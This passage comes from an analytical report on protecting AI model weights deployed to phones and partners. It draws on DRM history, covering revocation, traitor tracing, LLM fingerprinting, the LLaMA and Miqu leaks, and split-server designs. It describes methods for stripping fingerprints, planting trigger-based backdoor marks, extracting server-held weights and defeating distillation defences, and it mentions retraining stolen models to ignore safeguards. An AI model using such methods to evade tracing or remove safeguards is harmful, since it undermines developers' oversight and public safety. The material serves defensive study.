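An AI developer can avoid this mistake by giving each device a random key that reveals nothing about the others. But if the developer calculates device keys from a master secret to save storage, the security of every key depends on that secret, which should never leave the developer's secure hardware.

### Servers that accept revoked devices

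A revoked AACS player can't decrypt new discs, whatever anyone else does. In other systems, revocation is a list that somebody has to check.

Android's attestation keys, which phones use to sign statements about their software, work this way. Google publishes the serial numbers of revoked certificates, but revocation only works if a developer's server checks that list as well as the signature. Revocation can also hurt honest customers, because revoking a key shared by a batch of 100,000 phones could make them all fail attestation. People with a leaked key have the same reason as SlySoft to keep quiet about it.

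Streaming services have been reluctant to turn customers away. *WideLeak* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2021) tested ten popular apps on a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone that no longer received security updates. It ran Widevine 3.1.0, when the current version was 15.0. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to issue it the keys it needed, but the other seven, including Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, still played films on it. The researchers then decrypted films from six of those seven, though only at 960 × 540 resolution. The exception was Amazon, which used its own protection on phones like this.

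Patat and colleagues suggest that the services cared more about reaching customers than about following Widevine's revocation rules. An AI company selling subscriptions would have the same incentive. It should turn away old phones with known flaws first, but most of their owners have done nothing wrong.

The researchers also found that each service gave all its subscribers the same content keys. An attacker with one neglected phone could therefore get a key that decrypted every subscriber's copy of the film at that quality.

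### Many keys, one set of weights

A developer can improve on this by encrypting the model separately for every phone, but a thief still needs only one phone's key, because every phone decrypts the same weights. Revoking that key stops the phone from decrypting the next model, but it doesn't affect the thief's copy of the weights, which is already decrypted.

An update doesn't reach the copy either. When Chrome replaces Gemini Nano with a newer version, a copy in another folder stays as it was. Suppose researchers find that a model gives dangerously good advice on making a poison. If the model runs only on a server, the developer can change it or withdraw it for everyone the same day. If it runs on phones, the developer can send an update to those that connect. But anyone with a stolen copy can keep using the old model and train it to ignore its safeguards.

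Revocation is also less useful to an AI developer than to a film studio. When a studio revokes a leaked key, the key can't open later films, which are entirely new works. But a new version of a model may be only slightly better than the one it replaces, especially if the developer made it by training the old one a little further. In that case, a thief who has the old model already has most of what the new keys protect.

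Updates are more useful when the thief wants to attack the model that customers run. Guyomard and colleagues used their copy of SafetyCore, Google's filter for explicit pictures, to make pictures that fooled it. If Google replaced the filter on everyone's phone, the team would have to test those pictures again. Some would probably still work, because inputs that fool one model often fool similar ones, but the stolen copy would be less reliable for predicting what fools the new filter.

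### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of a large model's weights happened without anyone breaking any protection. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them.

The link led to a torrent, which lets people share a file by passing on the parts they have already downloaded. The full set of models took up more than 200 GB but still spread. By mid-March hobbyists had adapted the smaller models to run on laptops.

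Meta sent takedown requests, and GitHub removed a popular download script in March. This made the weights less convenient to find, but a torrent has no central server from which a company can have the file deleted. The requests also couldn't affect copies people had already saved.

Meta's licence had more influence on people who wanted to stay within the law. The Vicuna team initially published only the differences between their chatbot's weights and those of Meta's LLaMA, on which it was based, so users had to get the LLaMA weights separately. Such legal pressure can keep a stolen model out of respectable products and off major websites, but it does much less to stop private use.

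In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. After that, few people had reason to want the leaked version. The original LLaMA models also had little safety training to remove. For these two reasons, the leak shows how hard it is to take a model out of circulation, but not how much harm a stolen one can do.

### What new keys can still protect

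Revocation can protect the next model if the developer finds out how the last one leaked and fixes the problem before sending anything new. A developer whose customers go online can act much faster than AACS LA, which has to wait for factories to press new discs. The developer's server can stop issuing keys to a suspect phone within minutes.

But the developer first has to know about the theft. AACS LA could examine SlySoft's product to learn which player SlySoft had broken. A rival company or a state that keeps a stolen model to itself gives the developer no product to examine.

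The new key also has to be safe from the method that exposed the old one. If the thief found the old key in badly written software, an update may be enough. If the flaw is in the chip's permanent startup code, the thief can extract each new key as it arrives. Revoking the thief's phone only forces them to buy another with the same chip.

Suppose the flawed chip is in 5 million of a developer's 100 million phones. To protect the next model, the developer has to withhold it from all 5 million, since a thief needs only one of them. It could send those customers a weaker model, or run the better one for them on a server. If it ships to twenty business partners instead, the choice is easier, because it can require them to replace the faulty machines before they receive the new weights.

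## Tracing a leaked copy to its source

A developer has to identify a thief before it can refuse them the next model. If every recipient has the same copy, the developer can't tell whose copy leaked. In traitor tracing, the developer gives each recipient a slightly different copy and records the differences so that it can match a leak to its source.

### Eight versions of a scene

AACS, the system that protects Blu-ray discs, has a tracing feature called sequence keys, which Princeton CITP explained in January 2007. The studio picks a few short snippets of a film and makes, say, eight slightly different versions of each. The disc contains all eight, encrypted under different keys. Every player has its own set of sequence keys, which decrypt one version of each snippet. All players can show the whole film, but the combination of versions varies between players.

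If a copy appears online, AACS LA can check which version of each snippet it contains. Each snippet cuts the number of suspected players by a factor of about eight. With a billion players, six snippets leave about 4,000 suspects and ten leave roughly one. AACS LA can then revoke that player's keys. In *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts*, Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu consider tracing of little use without revocation.

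Publishing the keys instead of the film still reveals which player they came from, because they open only that player's versions. A thief might be able to edit the differences out of the picture, but can't change a key without making it useless.

The studios were slow to use any of this. In February 2007 the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote for Princeton CITP that no disc examined so far used sequence keys. When Arnezami published a processing key that month, AACS LA could still narrow the search, since only about one player in 512 could have calculated that key. Putting different processing keys on different discs would have narrowed it further with each leak. Felten called the failure to do so a mystery. Readers suggested that the studios were still learning how to produce the discs, or that nobody needed a tracing scheme when all the hackers were using the same two PC programs.

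Felten didn't expect sequence keys to make AACS much more effective against clever attackers, who could extract keys from several players and mix the versions into a combination that no single player has. Tracing could also be slow. A paper from IBM, *A unified broadcast encryption and traitor tracing system*, describes a replacement that cut the time from tens of years to hours, and a newer version of AACS used it.

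### Marks in the weights

A model has much more room for marks than a film, because it has billions of weights and tolerates small changes to them. A developer could choose b groups of weights and nudge each group up or down in a secret pattern. Each group then stores one bit, and b independent bits distinguish up to 2^b recipients. Five bits are enough for 20 partners (2^5 = 32), and 27 are enough for 100 million phones (2^27 is about 134 million).

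With so few bits, though, a single damaged bit could lead the developer to an innocent recipient. Suppose each recipient's copy has a random pattern of 128 bits, and the thief's changes to the model flip a fifth of them. The leaked copy would still match the thief's pattern in about 102 places, while it would match an innocent recipient's in about 64, give or take six. Even with 100 million recipients, the chance that any innocent recipient's pattern matches as well as the thief's is below 1%.

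The developer wouldn't need to prepare 100 million separate files either. As on an AACS disc, one file could contain multiple versions of the same blocks. Nine small blocks of weights in eight versions each would give 134 million combinations, and extra blocks would help identify the source of a leaked copy even if some blocks were damaged.

The developer needs the leaked file to read such marks. If the thief only offers the model as an online service, the developer can send it prompts but can't inspect its weights. Some methods therefore train secret responses into the model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, start with an ordinary-looking question and list the tokens the model might answer with, from most to least likely. They skip the top ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at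 random. They then train the model to give this sensible but unusual answer every time. They trained 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs into Llama 3.1 8B without significantly lowering its test scores.

### When recipients compare copies

Two recipients who cooperate can subtract one file from the other to find every place where their marks differ. If the marks are random 128-bit patterns, they differ in about 64 places, and the recipients can't find the other 64. If they choose between their two versions at random wherever they see a difference, the resulting file still matches each recipient's mark in about 96 places, well above the 64 expected of an innocent recipient. But the marks of five colluders all agree in only about eight places, and a file mixed the same way matches each of them in about 68, which is too close to 64 for the developer to reliably tell them from innocent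 recipients.

Colluders can also average their weights. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that averaging removed the marks that existing methods put into image models, while the pictures stayed good. Their defence is to reorder, rescale and flip the signs of some weights differently in each copy. Every copy works as before, but averaging two of them combines weights that no longer correspond. On a standard measure of picture quality, where lower is better, the average of two copies scored 79 instead of 23. Colluders who know about this defence could try to realign the copies before averaging, much as the Collapse attack matched disguised columns.

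*BlackCATT* (2026) simulates averaging while training the marks into the copies, to prepare the marks for it. The marks also mostly survived when colluders took some layers from one copy and some from another.

Trained-in responses have a similar weakness. Colluders can ask all their copies each question and refuse to answer when the answers differ. Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving each secret response to a random selection of recipients. Suppose there are 2,048 responses and each copy has a 24.3% chance of containing each one, so a typical copy contains about 500. Three colluders will have about 29 in common, which they can't detect by comparing answers. An innocent recipient's copy will contain only about seven of those 29. In simulations with 2,048 recipients, roughly this many responses were enough to identify at least one of three colluders almost every time.

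The number of responses needed rises steeply with the number of colluders, K. In the worst case it grows in proportion to

2^K × K^(K+1)

so catching one of five colluders could take about 770 times as many responses as catching one of three. Adding more honest recipients costs very little.

### Marking models already in apps

Many app makers don't know how to mark a model. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that would let an app store do it for them. The tool takes the model out of the finished app, rebuilds it in an editable form, adds a mark and puts it back.

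The mark is a deliberate mistake. A small square in the corner of a picture of a stop sign, for example, could make the model answer "go straight". THEMIS creates the mistake without retraining the model. It feeds in pictures with the square and records the numbers X that enter the last layer and the scores Y that come out. It then swaps the scores of the correct label and the chosen wrong one, giving Y′, and calculates new weights

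W′ = X⁺(Y′ − b)

where b is the layer's fixed offset and X⁺ is a pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to dividing by X.

In tests on three kinds of image model, the mark worked on 93% to 99% of marked pictures when the tool had plenty of suitable data, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. When the tool had to generate its own data, the mark worked on 80% to 90% of marked pictures and accuracy fell by 3.5 to 12.8 points, and a medical app could hardly accept the larger losses.

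The THEMIS tool marked the models in 327 of 403 real apps (81.14%). Most of these apps left their models unencrypted, but the tool also extracted 19 of 21 encrypted models. The success rate measures how often the tool could add a mark without breaking the app, not how often the mark would survive a theft.

Huang and colleagues tested THEMIS's mark against only one kind of attacker, who trains an imitation from the model's answers. They argue that models in apps are read-only, which rules out fine-tuning and pruning (deleting weights that matter little). But THEMIS itself makes these models writable, and they published its code. THEMIS puts the same mark in every customer's copy. The mark could help an app maker show that a rival is using its model, but it couldn't identify the customer who extracted the model.

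### Surviving changes and attacks

People often alter models for innocent reasons. *SEAL* (2025) lists five common changes that a mark should survive: full fine-tuning, fine-tuning that trains only a few weights, quantization, merging with another model, and distillation. Distillation is the hardest to survive because it produces entirely new weights.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data erases some marks but often leaves enough to trace the copy. When Nasery and colleagues trained a marked model on a standard set of instructions, 77% of its secret responses survived when it had 1,024 of them, and over 60% survived when it had 8,192. *EverTracer* (2025) reports a mark that withstood pruning and merging, but notes that nobody had systematically studied attempts to erase such marks.

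Deliberate attacks work much better. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent methods, including the one with 24,576 responses that Nasery helped design. They assumed the thief runs the stolen model as an online service and knows how the marking method works, but doesn't know the secret questions.

The attacks exploit side effects of the marks. A model that has memorised a secret answer assigns it an unusually high probability, so the thief's software can watch for such probabilities and block the most likely words. Other methods use questions that look like gibberish, which a small language model can recognise and refuse. The attacks reportedly succeeded 100% of the time against eight of the methods, 94% against another and 65% against the last, usually making the service only slightly less useful. Comparing answers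 less strictly helped the developer somewhat, but rarely enough to defeat the attacks.

This is strong evidence against relying on secret questions to catch a thief who runs a service. It applies less to a thief who publishes the weights, because most of these attacks filter the model's answers and leave the marks in place. A developer that has the file can run the model without the filter, or look for marks in the weights directly, which the study didn't test.

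More recent methods assume a stronger thief. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) considers a thief who knows the marking algorithm, holds all the weights and can change either the weights or the text, but lacks the secret number used to place the mark. It counts an attack as successful only if the model remains useful. *VertMark* (2026) reports that its method resists attackers who know how it works. The designers of a method usually choose the attacks in such tests, so someone else may find a stronger attack.

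A thief who has several models can also combine their outputs. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (2026) found that this removes the watermarks from the resulting text if the developers marked their models independently, but not if they coordinated their marks.

A developer also has to avoid accusing the wrong partner. *WoE Wrote It?* measures detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A developer who checked a leak against twenty partners' marks at that rate would have about a 17% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the nineteen innocent partners. The developer would need to combine many tests before taking anyone to court.

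### The Miqu leak

In January 2024 a customer's copy of a model from the French developer Mistral leaked. Around 28 January an anonymous user called miqudev posted it on Hugging Face as *miqu-1-70b*, in three quantized versions ranging from 25.5 to 48.8 GB. The same day somebody posted a link on 4chan, where the link to LLaMA had appeared a year earlier.

People soon suspected Mistral, because the model expected prompts in Mistral's format and did very well in tests. In one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He described the model as an old one based on Llama 2, and the leaked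 version as "quantised (and watermarked)".

Mensch didn't say what the watermark was, whether each customer had a different one, or whether it had helped to identify the source. Mistral might have learned the source from its delivery records, or the employee might have confessed. The leak shows that a developer was marking copies for early customers, but it doesn't show that the marks helped to trace the leak. The marks also didn't deter this employee, who may not have known about them.

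Mensch proposed a change to the model's page, commenting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and they were still there ten months later.

By then other people had changed the model in most of the ways that researchers worry about. Somebody converted it back to higher precision, and Hugging Face hosts a fine-tuned version of the result. Somebody else made *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, also on Hugging Face, by stacking three overlapping sections of the model into a larger one and quantizing it again. A watermark would have gone through all these changes even if nobody was trying to remove it. But Mistral only had to examine the first files posted to find the original leaker.

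### Phone owners and business partners

A developer could put a different mark in the copy on each of a hundred million phones, but this would deter few serious thieves. The mark identifies a phone or an account, and a thief can buy a second-hand phone with cash and register it under a false name. Denuvo has had similar trouble identifying the cracker voices38. Even if the developer finds the right person, that person may live in a country whose courts won't help.

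Tracing is a stronger deterrent when the copies go to twenty known business partners, because a partner may lose more by being denied the next model than it could gain from a leak. Several partners could conspire to remove the marks, but each would have to trust the others to keep quiet. Marks are cheap enough that the developer can give every office or server its own copy and trace a leak to a small team, not just a company. Miqu's leaker might have hesitated if Mistral had announced this kind of marking in advance.

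The marks can't show whether an employee leaked the copy or an intruder stole it. The contract should therefore make each partner responsible for its own copies, which also gives the partner a reason to guard them. An accused partner could still reply that the developer has the same marked copy and might have leaked it. To avoid this argument, the developer could have an independent firm mark and deliver the copies, and never hold a partner's version.

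## Keeping part of the program on a server

A developer can keep part of the program on its own server. The other defences try to protect weights already on a customer's device, or limit the damage after somebody copies them.

How much protection a server adds depends on whether it only approves the program to run or also does some of the program's work. In an online check, the program needs the server's approval to run, but everything else it needs is already on the device. An attacker can fake the approval or remove the check. With withheld function, the server does part of the work and returns only the results, so an attacker has to rebuild that part to fake a correct reply.

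### SimCity and the online role-playing games

*SimCity*, a city-building game that Electronic Arts released in March 2013, required a constant internet connection even for people playing alone. The servers were overloaded, and many customers couldn't play for the first few days. Lucy Bradshaw, who ran the studio Maxis, said that the company's servers did part of the game's computing, according to PC Gamer's *Maxis explains the use of SimCity always-online DRM*. An anonymous insider disputed this in GameSpot's *SimCity servers aren't required, offline mode possible*.

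By 14 March a modder called UKAzzer could play SimCity offline indefinitely (Kato, *SimCity Modded For Offline Play*, 2013). The game normally disconnected players after 20 minutes offline, and the mod removed that limit (Tom's Hardware, *Play SimCity Offline?*). UKAzzer also examined the game's traffic and concluded that the servers did no calculation a PC couldn't do (MCV, *Bradshaw’s "straight answers" challenged by SimCity modder*).

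But the offline player had to reconnect to save a game, and the servers did keep track of trade and workers moving between neighbouring cities. Maxis needed six and a half months to rewrite that system to run on the player's computer, according to PC Gamer's *SimCity's upcoming offline mode the result of six and a half months*. Maxis had a reason to make the job sound hard, since it had said the servers were necessary. Still, the modder removed the timer within days, while Maxis took months to replace what the servers did.

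Online role-playing games such as *World of Warcraft* keep much more of the program on the server. The player's copy contains the pictures, sounds and maps, while the server controls how monsters behave and determines who wins a fight. Fans who wanted to run their own servers had to write that logic themselves, by studying the traffic and guessing the rules. They have succeeded with many games, so keeping logic on a server doesn't make copying impossible. But a fan's server only imitates the original, much as a distilled model imitates the model whose outputs it was trained on.

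In cloud gaming, the company runs the entire game and sends the player only video. When Google closed its cloud-gaming service Stadia in January 2023, games released only on Stadia, such as *Outcasters*, became unplayable because no player had a copy.

### A licence server for a model

A developer could encrypt a model and have a licence server release the key to approved devices. This is stronger than a yes-or-no check because the device can't fake the key, but once the key arrives, the decrypted weights sit in the device's memory. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that a cloud company's administrators can read model weights from a server's memory. A customer with full control of a laptop can do the same, so the licence server can't protect the weights after it first releases the key.

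### Splitting the layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the token is a list of numbers called a hidden state, so a developer can run some layers on the device and others on a server, sending hidden states between them over the internet. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a design in which the device runs the first few layers and the server runs the rest. In *RAC* (2026), the device runs the first and last layers and the server runs the middle ones.

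Mistral 7B has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, according to *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026). At 16 bits each, one token takes

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits = 8,192 bytes

to send to the server. If the server returns a hidden state of the same size, the total is 16,384 bytes per token. A 500-token answer then needs about 8.2 MB of traffic, compared with roughly 2 KB for the text itself. A 1,000-token prompt adds another 16.4 MB. Most home connections can handle this, though it could use up a mobile data allowance quickly.

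The delay is a bigger problem. The model needs each token before it can calculate the next, so an answer of *m* tokens takes *m* joint passes, as *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) explains. If a round trip to the server takes 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer includes 25 seconds of network delay. An ordinary hosted chatbot has the 50-millisecond delay only once, because its server can generate the whole answer without the device.

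A split model also doesn't work offline, and it gives up much of the privacy people expect from a model on their own device. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, recovered 94.2% of the tokens in short passages from the hidden states after the sixth layer of GPT-2, a small model. Their attacker had a copy of the device's layers, as a developer would.

### What the server's replies give away

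If the server holds one matrix of weights and returns the result of multiplying an input by it, an attacker can solve for the matrix after enough queries, just as with a layer on the device. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) designed a split that tries to prevent this. They break each important matrix into a sum of simpler pieces, ordered by how much each contributes. The server keeps the few largest pieces, W_C, and the device gets the rest, W_D. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten pieces in one part of the model made the model useless.

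The server hides the layer's input *a* by adding random numbers *r* before sending it. The device calculates

W_D(a + r) = W_D a + W_D r

and the server subtracts W_D r, which it has calculated in advance. It then adds its own part, W_C a, to get the layer's correct result. The device has done most of the multiplication without learning *a*.

In a simulation based on a simplified Llama 2, the server did only 1.5% of the operations, but this figure evidently leaves out the preparation. Calculating W_D r for fresh random numbers takes as much work as the original multiplication, as with the noise in partly shielded models, and reusing old numbers would expose the model to the kind of attack that Saini and colleagues described. The simulated network delay of 71 milliseconds also depends on a fast connection, because each split layer needs its own exchange with the server.

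In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) proved that the masked messages reveal nothing about the server's weights beyond what the model's answers reveal. Their overall guarantee assumes a "safe" split, in which the device's part of the model doesn't help an attacker who can already query the whole model. They didn't prove that any real language model can be split this way.

Methods that disguise the replies with less computation have failed. In some systems the server shuffles the numbers in each hidden state before showing them to the customer. A hidden state with 100 numbers has about 10^157 possible orders, too many to guess. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained hidden states that were nearly identical but shuffled differently. If one contains 0.913, −2.402 and 0.131, and another contains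 0.132, 0.912 and −2.401, the matching numbers are easy to spot. After matching them, the researchers could solve for the weights. The queries cost about $1 for each of two small models, and the recovered weights were in a different order but worked the same way.

A developer might keep only an adapter on its server. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model for one task. It costs little to host, but it is also easy to copy because an attacker has few weights to work out. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a company trains its adapter on a customer's data and shows the customer some intermediate results, called hidden states. From the hidden states for 32 examples, the customer could build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs.

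Attacks that used only the scores for the possible answers, without hidden states, reached about 94% agreement. That figure overstates the attacks' effect, because on the easier tasks a customer could already reach up to 92.2% by training a model on the same data without any attack. On the hardest task, the attacks raised agreement from at most 72.4% to between 82.9% and 93.0%, depending on the system.

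### How much the server has to keep

An attacker who has most of a model can fill in the missing layers with random numbers and train the result on the complete model's answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this attack in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*. They hid layers in secure hardware rather than on a server, but the attacker's task is similar.

The attacker used 51,000 queries to retrain each model. The table gives its average score on 16 tests as a percentage of the original's.

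| Model | Last layer hidden | First layer or layers hidden | Everything hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

Hiding the last layer achieved little. Hiding the first layer, or the first two in Phi-2, seemed to work as well as hiding the whole model, although these layers contained at most 6.25% of the parameters. The position of the hidden layers mattered more than their size. In Llama 2 7B, hiding any single layer before the fourteenth kept recovery near 20%, while later layers were easier to replace.

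But a recovery of 22% means the attack failed almost completely. The retrained models scored almost zero on maths and programming, and most of the remaining score came from tests where guessing earns points. The experiment therefore shows that 51,000 queries weren't enough, but it can't show whether hiding one layer is as safe as hiding the whole model when an attacker can make millions of queries. An attacker who already has 97% of the weights would probably need far fewer queries than one who has none.

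The result also doesn't transfer easily to a server. If the server runs the first layer, it must send that layer's output to the device for every token. These outputs give the attacker exact examples of what the missing layer does, which are much more useful for retraining it than the model's final answers. If the server runs the last layers, it can return only the chosen token, but withholding just one layer is then clearly not enough.

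Research on shrinking models by removing layers gives a rough idea of how many layers it might be enough to keep on the server. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found that a 16-layer model lost all its ability to call other programs when two layers were removed. Brief retraining repairs some of the damage. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), models kept about 60% of their normalised performance after losing a quarter of their layers, and 42% after losing half.

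Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, replaced missing layers with a single matrix and no retraining. They had the complete model, which a thief wouldn't. But these researchers wanted a smaller model and left the gaps unfilled or filled them very simply, while a thief can train full-sized replacements. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the exact share of the model a server should keep, but they suggest that a few late layers won't be enough. As the server's share grows, the split model becomes more like a hosted one, with an added delay for every token.

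### Sending the hard requests to a hosted model

A simpler arrangement is to put a small model on the device and a much better one on a server. The small model handles easy requests, such as summarising a message, and passes hard ones to the server. Apple's devices already work roughly like this, with its most capable models on servers. The device sends text instead of hidden states, so the traffic is small and the network adds no delay between tokens. Without a connection, the customer can still use the small model.

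The two models can also share a task. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) describes Minions, a system in which a small model on the customer's computer works through local documents with help from a hosted model. Hazy Research reports that this cuts the cost of using the hosted model by a factor of 5 to 30, with little or no loss of quality.

A thief can extract the small model from the device, so the developer should ship only one whose theft it can tolerate. The better model's weights were never on the device, so to steal that model, the thief would have to break into the developer's servers or distil it from its answers.

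Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning to make distillation harder. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an attacker can use another model to expand the summaries into plausible full reasoning, train their own model on that reasoning, and then improve it through trial and error. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that whether one such defence appears to work depends on how many queries and how much other data the attacker has.

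A server at least lets the developer count and limit queries. At a limit of 50 a day, one account would need almost three years to send 51,000 queries, but a thief with 100 accounts would need about ten days. The developer can look for such groups of accounts and close them.

Keeping the valuable weights on a server is the only approach that can do more than delay their extraction from a customer's device, because those weights are never on the device. However, the developer must run servers for as long as customers use the model, and customers can't use the best model offline.

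## What a few weeks of protection are worth to a game publisher

Publishers of single-player games usually ship the whole program to the customer. Many pay for Denuvo copy protection even though they expect somebody to crack it. They do this because a game earns much of its money soon after release. According to Mein-MMO's *20 Percent*, publishers sell the most copies, and at the highest price, while a game is new, and a game that sells far below expectations in its first month is usually a flop. A crack that arrives after most paying customers have bought the game does little damage.

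The economist William Volckmann, of the University of North Carolina, estimated the value of this delay in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*. He linked an early crack to a 20% loss of revenue.

### Comparing early cracks with late ones

Volckmann studied 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann used the number of new Steam user reviews and, for single-player games only, the average number of people playing as stand-ins. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes both measures.

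Volckmann compared Denuvo games that were cracked at different times. Comparing games that have Denuvo with games that don't would be misleading, because publishers buy protection for the games they expect pirates to want. Volckmann's method works only if the timing of a crack is unrelated to how the game would have sold without it. If crackers always started with games whose sales were about to collapse, for example, the crack would appear to have caused the collapse.

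Volckmann looked for anything that predicted a fast crack. heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that neither price nor user ratings did, and TechSpot adds that genre and popularity didn't either. Among games that interested crackers, the timing of cracks looked close to random.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives the main results, which the last column applies to a game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it:

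| When the crack appears | Share of total revenue lost | Loss for a $50 million game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release week | About 20% | $10 million |
| Week 6 | About 5% | $2.5 million |
| Week 12 | Close to zero | Close to zero |

KitGuru also reports that a crack reduced revenue by about 19% in each week. If that rate stays the same as a game ages, the total loss is simply

0.19 × the share of revenue still to come

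A crack in release week affects nearly all of a game's revenue, so it costs the publisher about 19%. If a crack at week six costs 5%, then about a quarter of the revenue (5 ÷ 19) is still to come, and if one at week twelve costs almost nothing, hardly any is. The week-twelve figure can't be right for every game, since some sell well for years, but it shows how heavily the result depends on early sales.

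Volckmann also estimated that, across all the games, Denuvo had protected a mean of 15% of total revenue and a median of 20%, according to the abstract quoted in TweakTown's *Piracy can reduce sales revenues by 20%*. KitGuru instead gives the average as 20%, and heise online applies both figures to the first twelve weeks rather than to total revenue.

The mean and median in the abstract are consistent if Denuvo saved the full 20% on most games and failed early on the rest, because the early failures would lower the mean but not the median. Mein-MMO's figures for how long Denuvo lasted support this reading. Crackers had broken the protection on a quarter of the games after about seven weeks, half after five months and three quarters after just over a year.

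### Fees and annoyed customers

For the $50 million game, delaying the crack from release week to week six saves $7.5 million, far more than the licence costs. According to a leaked contract reported by TechSpot, Denuvo charged €140,000 per game to protect remasters of the shooters *Crysis* and *Crysis 2* for the first 12 months, another €60,000 if the game reached 500,000 sales, and €2,000 for each month after the first year. A $50 million game would probably sell more than 500,000 copies, so its first year would cost €200,000, or about 3% of the saving. Denuvo may charge more for a big new game than for a remaster, but the fee would have to be roughly thirty times as high to cancel the benefit.

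The revenue a publisher loses by annoying customers is harder to estimate. According to a summary by the Rotterdam School of Management, Zike Cao's paper *Revenge after 'Freebies' Are Gone?* found that Denuvo significantly lowers a game's user ratings on the review site Metacritic. As the title suggests, some low ratings may come from people who had hoped to play for free. The publisher doesn't lose a sale when those people complain, but their ratings may put off others who would have paid.

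In the example, the game earns $47.5 million if no one cracks Denuvo until week six and $40 million if a crack is available immediately. Denuvo would therefore have to drive away about 15% of paying customers for the publisher to be better off without it.

### Weaknesses in the estimate

Volckmann's data can't show how many customers Denuvo drives away, because all 86 games had it. People who refuse to buy any game with Denuvo are missing from the sales of both the games cracked early and those cracked late. The 15% is an estimate of what Denuvo saves from piracy, before subtracting the sales lost from customers it drives away.

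Review counts and player counts are also imperfect measures of sales. A review counts the same whether the customer paid full price in the first week or half price a year later. Player counts include people who bought the game weeks earlier. If the most enthusiastic players write most of the reviews and are also the most likely to switch to a pirated copy, reviews will fall more than sales.

The claim that crack timing is close to random is also uncertain. With only 86 games, Volckmann could easily have missed a moderate preference among crackers for one kind of game. Timing also depended on the year, since crackers beat some games within a day in 2017 but left most new ones alone from 2020. Unless the comparison accounts for release year, changes in the games market could be mistaken for effects of piracy.

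The results also may not apply to games whose publishers didn't buy Denuvo. Publishers may lose much less than 20% on a small game that few pirates have heard of, or on a game that people buy mainly to play online, where a pirated copy is of little use.

Critics of piracy statistics often object that many pirates would never have bought the game. Van der Ende, Poort and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU*, asked people what they would have paid for the last game they pirated. About 55% would have paid at least the market price, but 28% would have paid less than about a quarter of it. This is a good reason to reject any estimate that multiplies illegal downloads by the price of a game. The objection doesn't apply to Volckmann, who measured the fall in legal activity, because people who would never have bought the game don't appear in those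 figures before or after a crack.

### Other evidence on piracy and sales

Surveys of game piracy have produced contradictory results. Van der Ende and colleagues questioned almost 30,000 people in six European countries for the European Commission. They estimated that every 100 illegal game transactions led to 24 more legal ones, though the estimate was not statistically reliable. They suggested that publishers were turning pirates into customers by offering extra levels or bonuses to people who paid.

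The Google-funded *Global Online Piracy Study* (Poort, Quintais and colleagues, 2018) surveyed nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries and found the opposite. It estimated that each pirated game displaced about two legal ones, with a 95% confidence interval ranging from a loss of almost four legal games to a very slight gain.

Such estimates are difficult because people who love games tend to both pirate and buy more of them. In a simple comparison, each additional pirated game went with 0.57 more legal ones. To separate the effect of piracy from that of enthusiasm, Poort and colleagues asked people whether they thought it was acceptable to jaywalk, use a flash in a museum or ride a bus without a ticket. These attitudes help predict who pirates games, but they shouldn't otherwise affect how many games someone gets legally. When the researchers used only the variation in piracy that these attitudes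 predicted, they estimated that piracy reduced the number of games people got legally.

A loss of two legal games for every pirated one is hard to take literally. The legal games included free ones, for which the estimated displacement was 1.73, compared with 0.73 for legal downloads. The researchers thought the figure for free games might be too high, because the people who mainly play free games may not be the ones who pirate.

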